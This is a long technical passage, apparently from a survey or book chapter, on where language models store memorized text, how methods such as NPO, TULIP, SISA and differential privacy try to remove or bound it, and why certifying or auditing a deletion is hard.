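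| Task | Random documents | Selected documents | The original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles by topic (accuracy) | 65% | 80% | 88% |
| Predicting web documents (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The selected documents closed about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy on the news task. The weights therefore contain a good deal of information about the kind of text used for fine-tuning. But the method works even when the public collection contains none of the true training data, so the fact that it selects a document is not evidence that the model trained on it.

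## Finding and removing stored data inside a trained model

The tests so far leave the model's weights unchanged, but researchers can also change the weights and see what the model loses. If switching off a few parts of a model removed one novel and nothing else, those parts would hold the novel, and deleting it would be simple. Nguyen and colleagues swapped weights and found that feed-forward layers held some of the random strings in their small networks. But those layers contain most of a typical language model's parameters, so the finding barely narrows down where a text is stored.

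### Memorized labels in image classifiers

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) found that image classifiers did not depend on most individual layers, including the last ones, to store memorized labels. Many researchers had thought that networks memorize unusual examples in their last few layers. Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label, which a network can reliably output only by memorizing it. After training, they reset one layer at a time to its starting values and retrained it on correctly labelled images, while the other layers stayed frozen. For most layers, the network still gave nearly every wrong label.

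They then removed individual neurons, each of which computes one of the numbers that a layer passes on. Removing about five often made a network lose a memorized label. These neurons were scattered over many layers. Changing the network's answer for a correctly labelled image required removing far more neurons.

Memorized text is probably harder to locate in the weights than a memorized label. A label from ten classes carries only 3.3 bits and the network outputs it in one step, whereas reproducing a 50-token passage takes 50 correct steps and perhaps 150 bits.

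### Separating recitation from reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that a language model uses for recitation in general. They started from the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the model's errors increase as its weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, some directions are very sharp, because a small change is enough to break the recitation. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when the loss is averaged over a large body of text. Suppose a step in one direction adds 10 bits to the code length of one passage in 10,000 and nothing to the others. The average increase is 0.001 bits. A step in a direction that the model uses for grammar might add 0.1 bits to every passage, which is 100 times as much on average.

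To find these directions, Merullo's team ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded which patterns usually reach it and how much the loss depends on its outputs. They could then write the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Here vⱼ is a pattern in the inputs with average strength μⱼ, uᵢ is a pattern in the outputs to which the loss has sensitivity λᵢ, and Cᵢⱼ is the size of the piece. The curvature of a piece is approximately λᵢμⱼ. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

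Merullo and colleagues edited feed-forward matrices in three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B and tested the model on passages it could recite before the edit. Given 64 tokens, the original model continued 99.9% of these passages exactly for another 48 tokens, and the edited model continued 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which learns which weights to switch off from a list of memorized passages, did nearly as well on similar passages, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The new edit needs no such list, although the researchers used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

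The fall in exact recitation to 3.4% may exaggerate how much information the weights lost, because a single wrong token makes a passage count as a failure. A model that got each token right 93% of the time would complete only about 3% of 48-token passages. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average exact match doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have fully removed the memorized text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back. Comparing the passages' code lengths before and after the edit would be a better way to measure how much the weights still store.

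The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The damage to arithmetic might mean that the model had memorized many sums, but Merullo and colleagues point out that precise calculation might also use weights that few other tasks need. The edit reduced accuracy most on rarer kinds of facts. Accuracy fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but barely changed on the largest cities of countries.

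Recitation therefore depends on partly different weights from reasoning, but the weights don't divide cleanly into those for memorized text and those for everything else. The edit can't delete one book and spare another, because it removes whatever is rarely used. It also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, which adds about a quarter of a bit of loss per token.

### Why memorized text is entangled with language ability

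Removing a string of random tokens from a trained model is much easier than removing a story. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated material and switched those neurons off. One method was highly effective on the random tokens but much less effective on the ordinary stories. With both methods, removing the stories worsened the model's predictions on new text more than removing the random tokens did.

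The ferry sentence helps explain the difference. When a model trained on the timetable recites it, general knowledge supplies 72 bits and memory only 21. The memory adjusts probabilities that the model computes mostly with the weights it uses for all other English text. General knowledge doesn't help predict a random string, so there is less reason for memory and general knowledge to be mixed.

Training may favour mixing memorization with the network's other features. For a simplified linear network, Ghosal and colleagues prove that gradient descent does not reach the solution that keeps memorization in separate features. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and reusing existing features requires smaller weights than building new ones. The proof depends on assumptions that real language models don't satisfy, but it fits their experimental results.

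### Confining memorization during training

If training mixes memorized text with general ability, a different training method might keep them apart. Maini and colleagues reserved some neurons for memorization and let each training image activate only its own small share of them, while the remaining neurons were always active. On CIFAR-10, switching off the reserved neurons after training cut the network's accuracy at reproducing memorized wrong labels from 99% to 3%, with little effect on correctly labelled images. The correctly labelled images it got wrong were mostly atypical or ambiguous, as expected from Feldman's argument about rare subtypes.

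For text, Ghosal and colleagues first tried a stricter separation, in which repeated passages could change only the reserved neurons and all other text could change only the rest. The model learned less, because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated passages. Switching off the reserved neurons also still hurt its general predictions, because the other neurons had come to depend on them during training.

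The second design, called memorization sinks, trains the shared neurons on every passage. Each passage also activates some of the reserved neurons, and its identification number determines the same selection every time it appears. Training on other text keeps overwriting the passage's specific details in the shared neurons. The reserved neurons are trained on less unrelated text, so the memory can build up there.

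The experiments used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary training, the loss on repeated passages was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. With the new design, switching off the reserved neurons closed at least half of this gap, and the models still predicted new text about as well as ordinarily trained ones.

Closing half the gap can still leave a lot of stored information in the shared weights. If an unseen passage takes 150 bits to encode and ordinary training would reduce this to less than 1 bit, closing half the gap would raise it only to about 75. Sampling would then produce the passage about once in 10²² attempts, too rarely for anyone to extract it that way, but the shared weights would still hold about 75 bits of it. The method also depends on recognizing copies of the same text during training. In small-scale tests, it still worked despite errors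 in 10% of the identification numbers, but not in 50%. Ghosal and colleagues have not yet tested it against determined attempts at extraction.

### Unlearning after training

Models already in use were not trained this way, so researchers have developed machine unlearning methods for them. The training examples to be deleted are called the forget set. The ideal result, called the retraining target, is the model that training from scratch without the forget set would have produced. Retraining a large language model for each request would cost far too much, so most methods make limited changes to the existing weights, intended to approximate the retraining target.

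The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make each passage in the forget set less probable. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, point out that nothing in this procedure tells it when to stop, and that it can soon damage the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adds a brake. Let r be the natural logarithm of the passage's current probability divided by its original one. NPO minimizes

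−(2/β) log σ(−βr), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

At the start, r is 0 and the update is the same as in gradient ascent. As the passage becomes less probable, the update shrinks in proportion to σ(βr). With β at 0.1, for example, it falls to about half its initial strength once the passage is 22,000 times less probable. Both methods usually include a second term that keeps the model's behaviour steady on other data.

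Making a passage improbable does not remove all information about it. Di Gennaro's team stop the unlearning process when most tokens of the target text no longer have high probabilities. They prove that if 40 tokens of a 50-token passage have probabilities of at most one half, the model will produce the passage less than once in a trillion attempts. But a model that only just met this condition could encode the passage in as few as 40 bits, compared with perhaps 150 for a model never trained on it.

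Newer methods change the model's internal states instead of just its outputs. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) first looked for where in the network an answer forms. They fine-tuned one model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and another on the same data with 5% of the questions removed. On the removed questions, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because many tokens follow from grammar or from the words before them. The researchers then copied the first model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, into the second model at the same layer. When they did this at a certain layer or any later one, the second model got every token right, although its remaining layers had never trained on the answers.

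The layer at which this began to work varied widely between tokens. TULIP therefore picks a layer for each token separately. It finds the point from which the correct token stays the model's top choice, and trains the layers up to that point so that their output no longer favours the token. This table compares the resulting 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one that never trained on the forget set:

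| Method | 1% of questions forgotten | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with a term for other data | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The scores are p-values from a test of whether the two models favour correct answers over wrong ones to the same degree. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the models differ. A high value means only that the test found no clear difference. TULIP did less well on a smaller Llama model, where its score for 10% of the questions was 0.16. All of these models learned the facts in a short fine-tuning run, so the results may not apply to text from the original training data.

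### What comes back

Rounding the weights normally makes a model lose memorized text, as Sasi found with the Pythia models, but it can also restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports results for several unlearning methods that include a term to protect the model's other abilities. The models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget at full precision, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

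A likely reason is that these methods move each weight only slightly. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, an unlearning change from 0.31 to 0.33 disappears because both values round to 0.3. Plain gradient ascent, without the protective term, seemed to survive rounding, but only because it had ruined the model.

Further training can also reverse unlearning. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, put a 6-billion-parameter model through long series of deletion requests for scientific abstracts and computer code, then briefly trained it again. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on other training text. The table gives both figures after unlearning and after the further training:

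| Method | Further training on | Forget set | Other training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small steps | The forget set | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, large steps | The forget set | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| NPO, small steps | The forget set | 51.0% → 82.7% | 52.3% → 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent on selected weights | Half of the other training text | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |
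| Gradient ascent on selected weights | Unrelated text | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

The first three rows are for 100 requests and the last two for 50, with a protective term for other data.

In the first two rows, unlearning made the model almost useless. Brief training then repaired nearly all the damage in the first row, but the damage in the second was permanent. Accuracy right after unlearning was similar in both cases, but the model's internal states had shifted about 12 times as far in the second. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring these shifts as well as accuracy. In the last two rows, the forget set mostly stayed forgotten while the model kept much of its other ability, which they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting.

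### Hidden or relearned?

When forgotten text comes back, it may have stayed in the weights, hidden by small changes elsewhere in the network. Or the model may have relearned it from the new training data or inferred it from related text. The first row of the table is consistent with either explanation, because the further training used the forget set itself. Accuracy ended slightly above its original level, so the model must have learned something from that set.

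The recovery on other training text is better evidence that unlearning hid information instead of removing it. Brief training on the forget set could hardly have taught a nearly useless model to predict this other text from nothing, so most of the ability must have survived unlearning. Rounding the weights is also informative. It gives the model no new text to learn from, so anything that returns must come from information already in the weights.

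Even then, the recovered knowledge may not be specific to the forgotten data. Kim's second model could predict 61% of the answer tokens without having trained on the answers. If unlearning lowered that figure to 20%, a return to 61% would restore only the model's general ability to guess. To tell the difference, researchers need to apply the same rounding or further training to a control model that never trained on the data. Suppose that training on related text raises the unlearned model from 20% to 80%. If the control also reaches 80%, the result is not evidence of leftover data. If the control reaches only 65%, the 15-point difference is evidence that the unlearned model still held some of the data.

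Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on small images in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works on preventing and removing memorization. They used several methods to remove one of ten classes of images from a model, then tried to restore the class with limited changes to the weights. They did the same with a model retrained without the class. Recovery after fine-tuning was close to that of the retrained model, but recovery after gradient ascent, and after a method that estimates the influence of each example, differed markedly from it. They conclude that many unlearning methods are shallow. The result is only indirect evidence about text, because the models were image classifiers trained on specially altered pictures.

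The control also matters for the apparent successes. A model that had never trained on the abstracts and code in Xu's experiments would probably still predict many of their tokens, as Kim's did. An accuracy of 31.5% may therefore be well below that model's. If so, the method removed or blocked general knowledge along with the forget set. The Hubble models would suit this comparison for text, since each has a matching version that never trained on the inserted passages.

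### What counts as unlearning

Much of the research on language models never makes this comparison. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for methods that aim at the retraining target for a specified forget set. Training a model to refuse a question, replacing one fact with another or filtering its output may all be useful, but they are different goals and need different tests. Common benchmarks mix these goals:

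| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles and books | Only in its membership test, not in its scores for recited text and knowledge |
| RWKU | Knowledge about the real world | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security | No |

Without a comparison to the retrained model, a lower score on the forget set looks like a better result, and a model that refuses every question looks best, even though the retrained model would often give a partly correct answer. Yoon and colleagues also want tests for skills that a model gained from the forget set. For example, a model might have become better at mathematics by training on solutions that its developer had no right to use. If it stops repeating those solutions but stays just as good at new problems,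 the data may still be influencing it.

Yoon and colleagues accept that nobody can retrain a frontier model for each experiment. They suggest using a smaller retrained model, or a copy saved before the model was trained on the data, as long as researchers say what the substitute can and cannot represent. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's refusal to answer does not establish that the data was removed, and neither does a change in its weights. Passing a set of recovery tests supports a claim only about those tests, and a formal guarantee that the model is close to one retrained without the data needs a proof.

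An unlearning method that tries to stop a model from giving an answer can also suppress it too much. Suppose the ferry's departure time was on a deleted timetable page and also on a tourist website that stays in the training data. A model retrained without the timetable page might still give "noon" a probability of 60%. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, show that if retraining would leave a set of answers with probability ρ, and unlearning pushes it down to at most α, the two models' predictions differ by at least ρ − α. A method that cut the probability of "noon" to 1% would therefore differ from retraining by at least 59 percentage points. If the method suppressed only the exact wording of the timetable, the model could still reveal deleted details in other words.

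Cong and colleagues' method estimates how much the forget set contributes to each prediction and subtracts that amount. Two small assistant models make this estimate while the main model runs. One represents the forget set together with similar retained text, and the other represents only the similar text, so that the system can add back what should stay. They report 22% less leakage than with an earlier method on questions where forgotten and retained data overlap. But the main model's weights do not change, so they would store as much of the forget set as before even if the corrected outputs exactly matched those of a retrained model.

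## What certified unlearning can and cannot guarantee

Researchers judge most unlearning methods by tests, and a test can miss information that is still in the weights. Certified unlearning is deletion with a proof that the resulting model is statistically close to one retrained without the deleted data. An early example of the need for it came from UK Biobank, which holds the genetic and medical records of half a million people. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. By then, researchers had trained thousands of models on the data.

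### What the proof has to show

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. There is no single correct set of weights for a deletion method to aim at. Ginart and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions. Let A(D) be the model that a training algorithm A produces from a dataset D, and let D₋ᵢ be the dataset without record i. A deletion operation R is exact if, for every dataset and every record,

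R(D, A(D), i) has the same distribution as A(D₋ᵢ)

Exact deletion is often too expensive, so most certified methods allow a small difference. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use in their survey, the following holds for every set S of possible weights, and also with the two models swapped:

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + ζ

If ε and ζ are both zero, deletion is exact. If ε is 0.1 and ζ is negligible, a recovery attack that succeeds on 10% of retrained models succeeds on at most about 11% of unlearned ones. This bound holds for any attack on the weights, including rounding, further training and methods not yet invented.

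The guarantee is relative to retraining without the forget set, so the model may still contain the deleted text. If the training data contains 1,000 copies of a novel and the forget set lists 900, even perfect deletion leaves a model trained on the other 100. The guarantee also does not imply privacy. Ginart and colleagues point out that a program that publishes its whole dataset supports exact deletion, because it can publish the dataset again without the deleted record.

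### Retraining everything or one part

Retraining from scratch on the remaining data always meets the definition, but it takes a lot of compute. Other exact methods need less because they arrange the training so that most of it does not depend on the deleted record.

Ginart and colleagues did this for k-means, a method that sorts data into groups and represents each group by its average. They rounded the averages to a coarse grid. Suppose an average of 10,000 values between 0 and 1 is rounded to the nearest hundredth. Removing one value moves the average by at most about 0.0001, so the rounded figure changes only about once in a hundred deletions. The program uses records saved during training to check whether the deletion would have changed the result, and retrains only if so. Across six datasets, their two methods made deletion more than 100 times faster on average.

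Neural networks need a different arrangement. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA, which works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each.
2. Within a shard, training adds the data in slices, and the developer saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
3. To answer a query, all the models vote.
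4. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the copy saved before its slice and retrains that one model from there.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a single deletion affects one model in 20. If every stage of training makes one pass through all the slices so far, restarting from a random slice repeats about two-thirds of that model's training on average. The deletion therefore requires about 3.4% of the computation of full retraining.

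The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because they fall in different shards. The table gives Bourtoule's results for this arrangement, together with the number of shards that random requests would be expected to hit:

| Data | Requests | Shards hit, of 20 | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
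| House-number photographs | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Accuracy falls because each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy on harder tasks to about 2 percentage points by starting from networks already trained on other images, but the certificate then doesn't cover those images.

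Sharding would have further drawbacks for a language model. Twenty models the size of the smallest Llama 3 would each train on about 750 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and every query would have to run on all twenty. The 1,000 saved copies of the models would take up 32 terabytes at full precision, compared with 44 terabytes for FineWeb's text. Repetition is a more basic problem, because sharding saves the least retraining for the works a model is most likely to have memorized. A novel with 1,000 copies scattered through the training data would almost certainly be in all 20 shards, so deleting it would mean retraining every model.

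### Correcting the weights and adding noise

For some simple models, a calculation can replace retraining. Suppose the model is a single number w that minimizes the total of (w − x)²/2 over the values 2, 4 and 9, which makes w their average, 5. To delete the 9, first calculate the gradient that it contributed at w, which is 5 − 9 = −4. Then divide by the curvature of the loss on the remaining data, which is 2 because each value contributes 1. Adding the result gives 5 − 4/2 = 3, the average of 2 and 4. With many weights, the same correction is

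w′ = w + H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the deleted example's loss and H is the matrix of curvatures for the remaining data. This is called a Newton step. It is exact here because the loss is a quadratic function. For other convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, it lands close to the retrained weights but not exactly on them. Certified methods add enough random noise to hide the largest error the step could leave.

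The proofs are easiest when there are far more examples than weights. Zou et al. (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, studied the case where both numbers are large and grow in proportion, and found that one Newton step is no longer enough but two are. These methods cannot certify removal from large language models, because the models' losses are not convex and the Hessian H would be too large to compute, with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for 8 billion weights.

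For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues describe noisy fine-tuning on the remaining data. If the same noisy training process is run from the original model and from a model retrained without the deleted data, it becomes harder to tell from the final weights which starting point a run had as the noise accumulates. A proof requires a limit on how far apart the two starting models can be, and enough noise to mask that distance.

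The amount of noise is the obstacle for large models. Adding independent noise of typical size σ to each of d weights moves the weight vector by about σ√d, which is roughly 89,000σ for a model with 8 billion weights. Networks can tolerate many random changes to their weights, so a shift of this size doesn't rule the method out, but it makes it hard to give a strong guarantee while keeping the model useful.

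A developer can fully retrain a model of any size if they still have the data and can afford another training run. Sharding is more practical for fine-tuning, where a developer could train one adapter per shard on top of a frozen model, but the certificate would not cover the frozen model's own training data. The guarantees for Newton steps cover convex models, and researchers have mostly tested noisy fine-tuning on networks far smaller than current language models. Differential privacy provides the only formal guarantee that a developer has built into the pretraining of a billion-parameter language model, and that guarantee applies before anyone asks for a deletion.

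### Differential privacy as a limit on stored bits

A training algorithm has pure differential privacy with parameter ε if changing any one record changes the probability of every possible resulting model by a factor of at most e^ε. Developers usually obtain a slightly weaker guarantee by capping how far each example can move the weights in one step and adding random noise to the combined update.

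Pure differential privacy limits the number of bits that the weights can store about a record. Let X be the record and M the model, and suppose that an observer already knows every other record. Before learning X, the observer's probability for a given model is an average over all the records that X might have been. Each of those gives the model a probability within a factor of e^ε of the true one, so the average does too:

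p(M|X) / p(M) ≤ e^ε

The mutual information between the record and the model is the average of log₂ of this ratio, which gives

I(X;M) ≤ ε × log₂ e ≈ 1.44ε bits

The limit applies to every record separately, however unusual it is and however many parameters the model has.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in 2025, with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has an ε of 2 and protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens in the training data. If the guarantee were pure (δ = 0), the weights could store at most 2.9 bits about any sequence, given all the others. A sequence of ordinary text that long takes about 3,000 bits to encode, so the weights would store less than a thousandth of it.

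But the guarantee has a second parameter, δ, of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which adds a small allowance to every probability, like ζ in the definition of unlearning. An algorithm could satisfy the guarantee and still publish a whole record about once in 9 billion runs. The 2.9-bit figure is therefore a useful indication of scale but not a proven maximum for VaultGemma.

Repeated text weakens the guarantee much more. If a text appears in k sequences, the guarantee for all of them together has a parameter of kε, and δ grows to

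δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

For VaultGemma's parameters, this gives:

| Sequences containing the text | Limit in bits, if the guarantee were pure | δ for all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.0000000001 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.0000004 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 35 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 38 | More than 1 |

At ten sequences, the bit limit is high enough for the model to store one of the eight-digit secrets from Tan's experiments in full. At 13, δ exceeds 1, so this calculation no longer provides any guarantee. A more detailed analysis of the noise could guarantee some protection beyond that point, but the protection would weaken with each additional copy.

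A long text has the same problem even if it appears only once. A 130,000-token novel fills 127 sequences, so by this calculation the guarantee covers each sequence but not the novel as a whole. Someone whose name and address are on 50 web pages has much less protection than someone who appears on one.

The practical results were better than these worst cases. Google prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from training documents and found no detectable memorization of the next 50. It also reported that the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Feldman's argument about rare subtypes predicts this kind of loss in performance.

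Differential privacy can also serve as a weak form of certified unlearning. If the guarantee covers removing a record, the model is already close to one that never trained on that record, so the developer can meet a deletion request without changing any weights. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this as a substitute for unlearning because each record still contributes something to the model, and forgetting requires that it contribute nothing. With an ε of 2, the difference matters, because evidence from the model could multiply the odds that a record was in the training data by as much as e², or 7.4, raising an initial 1% chance to about 7%. For 100 deletions, ε would be 200 and the certificate would be worthless.

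### When the weights do not determine the right answer

Retraining, sharding and Newton steps all need the remaining data or some record of the training, but often neither is available. Someone who downloads an open-weight model never had its training data, and a company may have deleted its own copy. Forget-only unlearning uses only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that this approach cannot work for some learning methods.

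Their simplest example is a learner that places a threshold on a line of numbered positions. Each training example is a position labelled 0 or 1, all the 0s are to the left of all the 1s, and the learner returns the leftmost position labelled 1. Suppose one dataset has 1s at positions 40 and 45, and another has them at 40 and 90. The learner returns 40 for both. Retraining without the example at 40 gives 45 for the first and 90 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same model and the same deletion request in both cases, so it can't give the right answer for both.

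An unlearning method that chooses its output at random has the same problem. If N datasets lead to the same model but to N different models when retrained without the deleted data, the method has to divide its probability among N answers, so at least one of the right answers gets no more than 1/N. Retraining gives that answer every time, so the guarantee can hold only if e^ε is at least N, apart from small correction terms. With 1,000 such datasets, ε is at least 6.9, which would allow a test to succeed 1,000 times as often on one model as on the other.

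The gap between the possible answers can be as large as the data allow. For example, if five numbers must lie between −10 and 10, the lists −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 both have a median of 0. Removing two zeros from each list changes the medians to −10 and 10, respectively.

For a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, two datasets can produce the same weights before a deletion and weights any distance apart after it. Radić and colleagues give two datasets that share one example close to the origin. Before deletion, both produce the weights (10, 0). Without the shared example, one produces (5, 5) and the other (5, −5), which are 10 apart. Moving all the points ten times closer to the origin increases the distance to 100. No fixed amount of noise can hide a gap that has no limit, so no finite ε holds for every dataset,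 even when only one example is deleted.

Such cases exist for any learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on its training data, provided that τ examples are always enough to single out one rule. Radić's team built datasets that all contain τ + 1 copies of the examples that single out one rule, plus up to τ examples that point to a different rule in each dataset. The repeated examples outnumber the others, so the learner always picks the first rule. Once the repeated examples are deleted, the learner has to pick the rule that the remaining examples point to, but the model contains no information about those examples.

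The same problem arises with the ferry timetable. A model trained on it may predict a noon departure with near certainty, whether or not a tourist website in its training data also gave the time. An unlearning method that has only the model and the timetable page may therefore be unable to determine whether the model should still predict noon after the deletion.

### How much a model has to store to support deletion

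A learner that stores its whole dataset can always support forget-only unlearning by working out which data remain and retraining on them. Radić and colleagues ask how much less would be enough, and give a lower limit on the mutual information between the training set and the model, including any extra notes the learner saves with the model.

The threshold learner's training examples lie on a line of N positions, divided into n equal sections with one example at a random position in each. If N/n is 1,024, each example's position within its section carries 10 bits. With n = 200, suppose the first 99 examples are labelled 0 and the rest 1. The ordinary learner returns the position of the 100th example and stores nothing else, so the model holds 10 bits about its training set.

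Now suppose that anyone may ask for the deletion of any 100 examples. One request could remove the 100th example and 99 of those labelled 0, which would make the position of the 101st the right answer. Another could remove the 100th, the 101st and 98 of those labelled 0, which would make the position of the 102nd the right answer. There are 100 requests of this kind, the last of which makes the position of the 200th the right answer. Each right answer is a different random position. Any of these requests could come after training, so the model has to store all 100 positions, or about 1,000 bits. That is half of the 2,000 bits in all the positions, and 100 times what ordinary training keeps.

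The argument does not require the requests to arrive one after another. They are alternatives, and the model must be able to handle any one of them.

The figure of 1,000 bits assumes that the method almost always gives exactly the right answer. If β is the limit that the guarantee sets on its chance of error, m is the number of deletions and q is N/n, the model must hold at least

m × [log₂ q − β log₂(q−1) − h(β)]

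bits, where h(β) is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability β. The requirement falls from 1,000 bits to 853 if the method may be wrong 10% of the time, and to 400 if it may be wrong half of the time. Weaker guarantees therefore need less storage. The proof also requires n to be at least twice m.

The contrast is even sharper for ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear model that keeps the coefficients small. Suppose a category has equal numbers of examples labelled +1 and −1. Its fitted coefficient is 0, whether there are one, two or three of each. With a penalty of 1, deleting one +1 example changes the coefficient to −1/2, −1/4 or −1/6, respectively. Radić and colleagues build datasets in which every coefficient is zero, so the fitted model holds no information about which of these datasets it was trained on. To support single deletions without error, the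 model would have to hold about 0.2 bits per training example, or 1.6 million bits for 8 million examples.

An ordinary threshold is one number from a fixed list and cannot hold 1,000 bits. Radić and colleagues note that a learner that supports deletion may therefore have to produce a different kind of output, such as the threshold and a list of the next hundred positions.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (2025), without restricting the method to the trained model and the forget set. They asked how much memory a program needs to report, after deletions, whether the remaining examples are all consistent with some rule of a given type. Their lower limit depends on the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of examples in which the earlier labels never determine the next one. For thresholds,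 if positions 100, 99 and 98 all have the label 1, position 97 could still have either label, and the sequence can continue this way along the whole line. The eluder dimension therefore grows with the number of positions, even though learning a threshold needs only a few examples.

The limit from Cherapanamjeri and colleagues depends only on the type of rule. The later limit from Radić and colleagues can cover methods such as ridge regression because it depends on the training algorithm and the particular deletion requests.

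Neither result gives a number of bits for a language model. A large network may already store enough about its training set to determine some retraining targets, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a certified method could use that information. Forget-only methods can still work when the forget set hardly affects the model, when other data can replace the missing data, or when the goal is only to stop certain outputs. The results show that a developer can't promise to meet every deletion request from the weights alone.

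### Checking that a deletion took place

A person who asks for deletion usually has to trust the company that carries it out. Bourtoule and colleagues, for example, assume that the provider is honest. The person can't verify the deletion by inspecting the new weights, because unlearning is defined by a comparison of probability distributions over models, and the new model is only one sample from such a distribution.

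Thudi, Jia and colleagues made a stronger objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022). Different datasets can lead to the same weights, so a developer could claim to have deleted a record without changing the model. A log of the training run can't prove which examples were used either. Training normally moves the weights according to the average gradient of a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average, just as 2 and 8 have the same average as 4 and 6. A dishonest developer could find other examples that give nearly the same update and write those into the log. Thudi and colleagues conclude that outsiders can check only whether the developer ran a particular algorithm designed for inspection.

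Testing the model's behaviour also has limits, even when the developer is honest. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 image models, many of them without one particular example, and found that a membership test often could not detect the omission. In one comparison, 7.8% of the deletions became detectable only when the test used more of the network's internal values than those that determine its classification. Because these models had never trained on the example, a test that finds no change is poor evidence that a deletion failed.

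A smaller task shows how a test can miss a deletion. The training data pair each of 16 colours with each of 16 shapes, and the model generates pairs at random. If a model has never trained on red circles, it should produce the other 255 pairs equally often. An auditor who counts colours and shapes separately sees slightly fewer red items and slightly fewer circles. But deleting red triangles also leaves fewer red items, and deleting blue circles also leaves fewer circles. With 1,020 outputs, tests based on separate counts could not reliably identify any of the 256 possible deletions. Counting whole pairs in the same outputs detected all of them with few false alarms, since a pair that the model can still produce has only a 1.8% chance of never appearing in that many outputs.

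Luo and colleagues prove that this problem grows with the number of possible deletions. Suppose an auditor summarizes a model in r independent numbers and uses a weighted sum of them to detect each of n deletions. If every sum is at least 1 for its own deletion and at most ρ in size for any other, then

r ≥ n / (1 + (n−1)ρ²)

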